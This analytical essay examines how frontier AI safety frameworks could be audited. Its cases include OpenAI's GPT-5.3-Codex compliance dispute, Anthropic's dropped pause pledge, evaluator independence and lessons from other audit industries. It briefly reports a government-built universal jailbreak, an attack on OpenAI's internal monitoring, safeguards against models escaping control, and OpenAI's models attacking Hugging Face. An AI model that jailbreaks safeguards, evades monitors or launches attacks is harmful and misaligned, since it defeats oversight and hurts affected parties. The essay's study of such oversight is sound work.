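OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than a competitor's. An auditor can easily check for a public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend partly on how safe the competitor's model is, and the competitor has no duty to give OpenAI's auditor access.

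#### Amending the text

OpenAI reviews its list of tracked dangers "periodically or when we learn significant new information". It could therefore remove a danger, and the commitments that go with it, without breaking the framework. An auditor can insist that the company follow the version in force on the day of a decision, but cannot stop it from changing the framework before that day.

### What a comparison of twelve frameworks found

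OpenAI's wording is firmer than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with those of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results.

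Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would score 51%.

These totals depend on an ambitious benchmark and on the researchers' judgement. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly. The scores for individual clauses are more useful to an auditor because each comes with a quotation and the reasoning for the score. The auditor can use them as a list of weak wording to raise with the developer, after checking that the wording is still in force.

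Stelling and colleagues found that developers often commit to "developing" safeguards rather than naming them. Google DeepMind, for example, promises "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". The weakest area was protection against models that escape human control, where the median score was 6%. Commitments on information security were more precise, probably because security teams can use established practices. The best framework scored 74% there, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. An auditor should therefore expect to find more testable criteria in the security chapters.

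Few frameworks provide for internal audit. The paper's summary lists seven of the twelve companies as scoring zero on this, but its detailed results list nine. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under the company's independent internal audit. If no internal auditor has worked on a framework, the outside auditor may be the first person to turn its commitments into testable criteria.

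Developers had also softened some promises between versions. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example to define one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the next version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Each change replaced wording an auditor could test with wording open to argument. The companies may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

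### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 and explained it at length. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's commitment to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the required safeguards were ready.

One reason was competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a very expensive slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

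Gallagher criticises the change but agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The pledge was also weaker than it looked, since a clause in the 2025 version, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection.

An auditor covering all of 2026 would have to test whether Anthropic kept the pledge until version 3.0 took effect, and ignore the pledge after that. If Anthropic had continued training a model without the required safeguards, the auditor might have found a breach in January but not for the same conduct in March. Readers comparing Anthropic's results from year to year would need to know that the criteria had become easier to meet.

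Karnofsky's account also suggests where bias is likely. If a finding of dangerous capability would seriously harm a company, the auditor should look hardest at decisions that a model falls just below the threshold. Dropping the pledge may make those decisions more honest, but it also removes the strongest promise an auditor could have tested.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

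OpenAI's framework calls for several safeguards when a model is rated High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put this protection in place and had therefore broken its own framework, which California law had made binding a month earlier. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

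The dispute is over how to read one row of a table. The column describing the risk refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The next column requires protection against misalignment but does not repeat the condition about autonomy. OpenAI says the condition still applies, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the protection. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

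The critics seem to have the better reading, because the requirement itself has no condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in models that are High in any category. The table fits OpenAI's reading if this response applies only to models with that autonomy, but it supports the critics if the response applies to every High model.

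OpenAI's defence also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. The company said it had no evidence of this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. The system card includes a finding by the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. An auditor should ask how OpenAI took this finding into account, although it does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

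OpenAI's actual safeguards were less disputed. The company monitored internal use of the model, but not in real time. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the report its framework requires for internal deployment risks. If the critics are right about what the clause means, OpenAI did not meet its requirements. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

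A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI had been using internally appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the founder of the Midas Project said "a plain reading" supported this. OpenAI evidently disagreed, because in September it called Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

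### Splitting one clause into testable statements

An auditor can make a vague clause more manageable by separating what the company did from how well it did it. OpenAI's framework lets the company deploy a model at the High threshold only if its safeguards are "robust and effective" and "sufficiently minimize" the danger of severe harm. For misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex in cyberattacks, the auditor could divide this requirement into six statements.

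| Statement | Evidence | Can the auditor settle it without asking OpenAI what it meant? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decided before release whether to treat the model as High | Dated decision and the test results behind it | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse were working on the day of release | System logs and settings | Yes |
| OpenAI tested those safeguards before release | Dated test reports | Yes |
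| OpenAI's leadership accepted that the safeguards were sufficient | Record of the approval | Yes |
| The safeguards were "robust and effective" | Test results and a pass mark | No |
| They "sufficiently" minimized the risk | An estimate of the remaining risk and a limit on it | No |

An auditor can't settle the last two statements even with plenty of evidence. OpenAI hired testers to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to give prohibited answers. In 1,375 hours of testing the monitoring system with earlier models, they found six that worked completely and 14 that worked partly. The UK's AI Security Institute then built one for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

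OpenAI still judged the risk to be sufficiently minimized, mainly arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that it would continue to monitor anyone who found one. An auditor could confirm every figure and still not know whether the company had kept its promise, because the clause does not specify how many hours of resistance are enough.

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not explicitly commit to using them. They also found that no developer set a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally giving no level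 of assurance.

An auditor who marks the first four statements as met can report that OpenAI followed a procedure. To reach a conclusion on the other two, they need OpenAI to supply a pass mark. If they choose one themselves, they have started to assess whether the safeguards are adequate.

### Why a non-specialist is likelier to accept the company's reading

A company asked to define a term in its own framework benefits from a lenient definition, and a generalist auditor may find it hard to push back. For example, OpenAI might tell an accountant that misalignment safeguards matter only for models with long-range autonomy, which sounds technical and reasonable. To challenge this, the accountant would have to know that people in the field read the clause differently and that the substitute tests might miss the ability in question, but the only experts involved in the audit may be the company's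 own employees.

A specialist evaluator would be more likely than the accountant to see the significance of the government finding about tens of hours of work and ask why it did not count. The accountant might not realise that the clause is open to dispute, and so might record the company's interpretation as fact.

This argument is based on reasoning, not on an experiment with auditors. Accountants also have an advantage, because they are used to clients explaining after the event what a contract or policy really meant, and they know to ask for documents from before the decision. A model tester might accept an explanation because it makes technical sense, without checking when the company first thought of it.

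### Keeping flexibility without changing the meaning afterwards

Developers have good reason to avoid very specific promises, because fixed rules in AI go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, and by July it had revised one of its main sets of hacking challenges to remove those that were trivial or did not test meaningful abilities. If the framework had tied the High threshold to a score on the old set, an auditor would soon have been checking compliance with a poor test.

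Whole frameworks can also go out of date. OpenAI began its latest rewrite as its models approached or crossed thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball argues California's law may be stronger for not prescribing what frameworks contain, since lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology.

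This is a convincing case for letting developers change their tests and safeguards. It is a much weaker case for letting them decide what a promise meant after seeing whether they kept it. A developer can record in advance how it interprets its promises and still be free to change its tests and safeguards.

Before the audit begins, the auditor would list every commitment that contains a disputed or undefined term. For each one, the developer would write down how it interprets the term, which test it will use and what result counts as a pass. An outside specialist would then check whether each interpretation is reasonable, because a generalist might miss one that unduly favors the developer. The developer could still revise an interpretation, but it would have to record the date and the reason, and the revision would apply only to later decisions.

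The auditor should publish these interpretations with the result. One of the conditions Ciferi lists for an audit under ISAE 3000 is that the criteria must be available to the intended readers. If "sufficiently" is defined only in a private note, readers who have only the framework do not have the full criteria.

If OpenAI had recorded in April 2025 its interpretation that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, critics could have called the rule too weak, but they would have had little basis for calling the release of GPT-5.3-Codex a breach. OpenAI would still have needed to name a test for that autonomy, and it did not have a robust one. Recording the interpretation would have exposed that gap ten months before the release.

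Most audits look back over a period that has already ended, so an interpretation written on the first day of the audit may still come after the decisions it covers. Ideally, the developer would write down its interpretation of a clause before the audited period starts. In a first audit, that is usually impossible, so the auditor should look for older evidence of what the company thought the clause meant, such as drafts, staff training or minutes of the committee that approved earlier models. If the company's preferred reading first appears when a model is ready for release, the auditor should not accept it as the settled meaning.

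## What expertise the audit needs and who can supply it

Once an auditor has a list of testable criteria, someone has to check the developer's conduct against them. Few people are qualified to check every criterion.

### Six tasks and the knowledge each one takes

| Task | What the auditor has to know | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing approvals and records | How to follow a decision through dated documents and notice gaps | A generalist |
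| Testing internal controls | How to sample cases and see whether a procedure works in practice | A generalist |
| Judging security | Computer security, including how a well-funded thief might steal model weights | A generalist with hired help |
| Judging whether a capability test drew out the model's full ability | How to get the best performance from a model, and statistics | A specialist |
| Judging threat models | Biology or hacking, sometimes including classified material | A specialist in that subject |
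| Judging safeguards | How attackers get around refusals, filters and monitoring | A specialist who can attack them |

Accounting firms routinely trace approvals and test controls, and frontier AI changes little about either task. If a framework requires new tests after every major update to a model, the auditor may need someone to explain which updates count as major. It can then sample those updates and look for the test reports.

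Large audit firms already employ security specialists who check access rights and encryption. But some frameworks also aim to protect model weights from well-funded thieves, possibly governments. A firm that normally checks business software would have to hire someone who knows how such thieves work.

Capability tests are harder to judge. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, which they call "elicitation". They may give the model better tools, let it attempt a problem many times, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. If they skip these steps, a dangerous model can get a low score. An accountant can confirm that the score in the developer's report matches the log, but won't know whether ten attempts were enough.

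The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, recommends that anyone repeating a developer's test understand both AI systems and the danger being tested, so a biologist should help with tests for biological weapons and a security specialist with tests for hacking. Reviewing a test's design requires the same knowledge. For example, developers often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice system, and the reviewer has to decide whether success reflects skill at real attacks or only at solving puzzles. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and a high bar for assessors also excludes most potential critics. Still, a reviewer without a security background probably couldn't judge which skill the exercises measure.

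Specialist evaluators may also be unable to assess threat models (accounts of who might cause harm, and how), because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. The Forum suggests outside help may be most useful here because developers lack the information themselves. For safeguards, the Forum concedes that reviewers who only read documents are worse at finding new ways around them than people who attack them.

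Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, proposes a stricter rule. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should match the development team role for role, and that any role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". That seems too strict for a compliance audit, since an auditor can check whether an executive signed a form without ever having trained a model. The rule is much closer to right for capability tests and safeguards.

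Some judgements are hard even for specialists. In November 2026 METR published a review of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An accountant could not have made that estimate or judged what to do with such a wide range. But METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers had predicted a speedup of at most 1.3 times for the year.

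### What accounting and certification firms offer

Accounting firms already sell several reviews that touch on AI. The most familiar in the United States is SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant examines the controls over a company's information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on changing them, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). Firms can also certify a company under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 certification involves testing what a model can do.

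AIUC-1 comes closer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 to certify AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, and AIUC retests the agents every quarter. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the product the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

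In AIUC-1 audits, an accounting firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), which describes itself as one of the 50 largest accounting firms in the country, announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor. It also advertises red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November, after AIUC had watched it audit a company that makes AI for customer service. Sensiba says only a few firms hold this accreditation. These claims come from the firms' own press releases, neither of which mentions testing a frontier model for catastrophic risk.

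The product is decent evidence that accountants and technical testers can work together, but it does little to show that the same firms could audit a frontier developer, because a model that can help make a pathogen is a very different problem from a customer service agent that gives a wrong refund.

AIUC also has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave paying clients inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that caused damage. That is a fair answer for ordinary business losses but works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer normally pays only up to the policy limit.

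### How few specialists there are

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. His nonprofit, Fathom, campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. Most evaluators cover only part of what developers promise in their frameworks. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, Apollo Research looks for deception among other things, and METR focuses on agents and the risk that developers lose control of them.

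METR is probably the best-known independent evaluator of frontier AI systems, but it is tiny compared with a large accounting firm. Business Insider put its staff at around 35 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In August METR reported about $71 million in donor commitments over six months, enough to pay about 140 people for a year at $503,000, the highest salary it advertises. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money. She had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers.

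Framework audits would quickly use up this supply. As a rough estimate, if each of the twelve developers with published frameworks needed five specialists for three months a year, the audits would take 180 person-months. That is equivalent to 15 people working full time, or more than 40% of METR's staff.

METR is already busy. Between late August and early November 2026, it published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, an attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring (with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit) and reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report. None of these is a compliance audit of a whole framework.

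Small organisations must also protect the secrets developers share with them. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and attackers later probed its public systems systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. A large accounting firm can afford more security staff, although it holds more clients' secrets.

### Accenture's work inside Anthropic

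The largest attempt to increase the supply is a partnership between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture, announced on September 18, 2026. Accenture will place evaluators, led by its specialist AI business Faculty, inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), their work will include attacking models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic adds that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", which is close to the purpose of a compliance audit.

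Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, and a fraction of it would train many evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will also work with other developers.

But Accenture has a great deal of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Accenture also expected its work with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt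 sales elsewhere in Accenture. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly. It says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter arguing that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate, a standard Accenture does not meet. The letter appears to come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Some of them could compete with Accenture for this work, which gives them a motive to support the rule, but the rule is still sensible.

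### Relying on an outside expert

Auditors have always needed other people's knowledge. If a mining company's accounts depend on the size of an ore deposit, the auditor can hire a geologist. ISA 620, the international standard on using experts in audits of financial statements, sets conditions for this, and ISAE 3000 sets similar ones for other subjects. The auditor must:

1. evaluate whether the expert is competent and objective;
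2. understand the field well enough to decide what the expert should do and to judge the result;
3. agree with the expert on the nature, scope and aims of the work;
4. evaluate whether the findings are adequate, which includes looking at the expert's assumptions, methods and data.

The auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion, including any part that relies on an outside expert's work. ISAE 3000 also requires the partner in charge to know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. A firm in which nobody understands frontier AI should therefore turn the audit down or learn more before accepting it.

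If the developer commissioned an expert's evaluation before the audit began, the auditor may use the report as evidence. But the developer probably chose the questions, so the auditor has to ask what the developer left out.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. An auditor who doubts a geologist can check a professional register, look up accepted methods and ask another geologist. AI evaluation has no equivalent register, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. If an expert reports that a developer's elicitation was "adequate", a generalist may be unable to tell whether the expert judged it carefully.

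Experts also disagree about methods. METR's best-known measure estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human comparisons rely on a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. An auditor who hired METR and relied on this measure would need to know about the dispute and decide whether it affected the conclusion.

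A careful generalist can still catch many mistakes in developers' safety arguments without a machine learning degree. The Frontier Model Forum lists some that reviewers often find, such as citing only the results that support the argument or treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. An accountant could have noticed, for example, that OpenAI's lack of evidence for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex proved little without a robust test.

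The auditor can ask its own expert similar questions, such as what result would have changed the expert's mind and which tests the expert wanted to run but couldn't. It can also pay a second expert to review the most important judgement without seeing the first expert's answer. A second review costs money and takes up the time of scarce experts, so the auditor should probably reserve it for decisions that put a model just below a threshold.

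### The specialists' ties to companies and to effective altruism

Specialist evaluators have a different problem because many of them know the people they assess. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff. It has disclosed that people working directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

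In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) credits METR for its candour but argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify it. For example, an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small to oversee Anthropic and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

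Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into research on the dangers of AI. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew on the movement's money, and that the same names recur across these organisations. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

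Another of Bak-Coleman's examples, Rajiv Dattani, connects this network to the accountants' new product. He is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and he co-founded AIUC, the AICPA's partner. A developer that chose AIUC to avoid METR's circle would not avoid it entirely.

METR's main reply is that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and funders associated with effective altruism. It does receive large amounts of free computing from the companies, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

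Another, more practical reply is that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked on nuclear safety, made this point to NPR. AI companies make the same argument, though they benefit from friendly evaluators.

Friendships and free computing would make an evaluator too gentle, while a strong belief that AI could cause a catastrophe would more likely make it too quick to see danger. METR has published findings unwelcome to developers, including holes in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it isn't simply controlled by the companies, though it could still treat them more gently in matters that outsiders never see. Evaluators who share their donors' outlook could also study the dangers those donors worry about most and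 neglect others, and METR's rules about company money would not prevent that.

Accounting firms have stricter and older rules. Their standards restrict financial and family ties to a client and limit when they can audit their own work. An accountant who breaks the rules can lose a licence, and people who relied on a negligent opinion can sometimes sue. These protections have limits too, because the client normally pays the fee. They also apply only to the accounting profession, so they bind neither METR nor Accenture, which is a consultancy.

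### Five ways to staff the audit

A developer could hire a generalist audit firm alone. This is the easiest option to arrange, and a large firm can trace records through a huge company better than almost anyone. It is reasonable if the audit opinion covers only records and controls and makes that limit plain. If the opinion covers the whole framework, the firm will have to take the developer's word on whether its tests and safeguards were adequate.

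A generalist could instead hire experts and sign the report itself. Readers would then have one accountable firm working under existing rules. But the firm could overrule or misunderstand its expert without readers ever finding out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to judge everything. She runs Schellman, which sells such audits, but most of the evidence supports her.

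A specialist firm working alone would make the best judgements about elicitation and safeguards. It might be less good at routine checks, such as confirming that a set of approvals is complete, and it could sign an opinion without an accountant's licence or insurance. No small evaluator covers biology, hacking, loss of control and corporate records equally well.

In a mixed team, an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator would each sign off on their own part of the audit. Homewood and colleagues' more ambitious tier uses this pairing. It costs more than a single auditor, and the contract has to settle what happens when the two disagree, but it reserves the scarce specialists for work that only they can do.

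A public body could avoid several of these problems. It needs no fee from the developer, it can see classified information, and a legislature can give it powers that the company cannot withdraw. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, has shown that a government can employ people with the skills. Hiring would still be difficult when even a nonprofit offers $503,000. A government that wants its AI companies to win also may not want bad news about them. Curi reports that the White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself.

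For the first audits, a team that combines an accounting firm with a specialist evaluator looks like the best choice. The accounting firm should handle records, controls and routine security. The specialist should decide which capability tests and safeguards to examine, and state its conclusion in the report in its own words, including any disagreement with the accountants. No single evaluator covers every danger, so the team will probably also need a biologist and a security expert from elsewhere.

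## What audits in other industries show about expertise and independence

No one appears to have published a controlled study in which generalist auditors and specialist evaluators checked the same developer against its safety framework. The case for a mixed team therefore depends on evidence from other fields, such as audits of factories, pollution and sustainability reports.

Expertise should help auditors notice problems, and independence should make them willing to report what they notice. The research on independence is much stronger.

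### Training and experience among factory auditors

Companies that buy goods from overseas factories often hire auditors to check working conditions against a code of conduct. As in a framework audit, the auditor compares what a company does with a private list of commitments. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Audit teams reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety.

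Better-trained audit teams reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's own courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to detect a manipulated payroll. Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference, and neither did training in the rules of a particular certification scheme.

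If the same is true of AI, a developer choosing an auditor should give more weight to what the firm's staff have practised than to their credentials. Someone who has spent months looking for flaws in capability tests is probably a better choice than someone with a certificate in AI management.

The study's design is fairly good, although it was not an experiment. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time. The auditing company told them that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it seems unlikely that it sent its best auditors to the worst factories. A bigger problem is that nobody independently checked how many violations each factory had. Well-trained auditors may notice more violations, or they may just be more willing to record them. Everyone in the sample was already a factory auditor, so the study can't show how an accountant new to the work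 would have done.

The same data contain evidence on independence. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, teams reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. The difference was about 0.6 violations, roughly the effect of four training courses. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than teams that did not. Returning auditors may become friendly with managers or keep looking at the same things. Rotating staff would help with both problems, but it is hard to do in frontier AI because there are so few specialists. All-male teams also reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

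Some audits miss problems that take no special knowledge to see. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Accountants compared with other reviewers

The study that comes closest to comparing generalists with specialists is about corporate sustainability reports, in which companies publish figures such as emissions, waste and water use. Some companies hire an accounting firm to check the figures, and others hire engineers or consultants.

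In *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019), four accounting professors summarise their study of 2,339 sustainability reports from 42 countries. Accounting firms had checked 530 of the reports and other reviewers 318. The professors treated a company's later correction of an error in its report as a sign that the reviewer had found the error. By this measure, the odds that an accounting firm detected errors were 2.08 times those of other reviewers. Accounting firms also seemed to prevent errors from recurring, while other reviewers did not.

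This is some evidence for generalists, though I would not call it strong.

A company that corrects many errors may have made many, and companies chose their own reviewers, so the more careful ones may have preferred accountants. The comparison also relies on only about 57 reports, the roughly 12% of the 472 revised reports that corrected errors and nothing else. Two of the four professors hold posts named after EY and Deloitte.

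The result is still plausible, because many of the errors were the kind accountants are trained to catch. The fragrance company Givaudan, for example, credited EY's review with finding mistakes in its energy, waste and water figures. An accountant who can trace such mistakes can probably also track down a missing test report. But the study provides no evidence about whether accountants can judge if a test drew out everything a model can do, which takes a different skill.

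Companies hire different kinds of firms for these reviews. Accounting firms did 63% of the reviews in the professors' international sample. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* describes a collection of 4,000 reports from 750 large American companies. In that collection, accounting firms did less than 20% of the reviews in 2020, while engineering and consulting firms did most of them.

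The international standard for greenhouse gas assurance requires teams that combine accountants with people from other fields, according to Ekasingh (2015), in *Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams*. A later field study, *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration*, examined past engagements and drew attention to how such teams work together, including whether members sufficiently discuss one another's contributions. Adding a specialist to the team may therefore achieve little if the accountants never discuss the specialist's findings.

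Mixed teams can also argue over who is in charge. Xu and Andrew studied Australia's attempt between 2007 and 2019 to register greenhouse and energy auditors from several professions. The government preferred Big Four accountants as team leaders, and rivalry between the professions followed. A framework audit could easily have the same problem.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence is a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 many of the state's most polluting factories have had to commission an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

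Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although the formal safeguards were otherwise good. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years.

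| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | Engineers re-measured 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors, in the second year |
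| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The ordinary audits were highly unreliable. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit. When engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were above the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements, because the usual fee did not cover the cost of collecting and analysing the samples.

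The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Most of the drop in pollution came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

#### Why the trial separates incentives from skill

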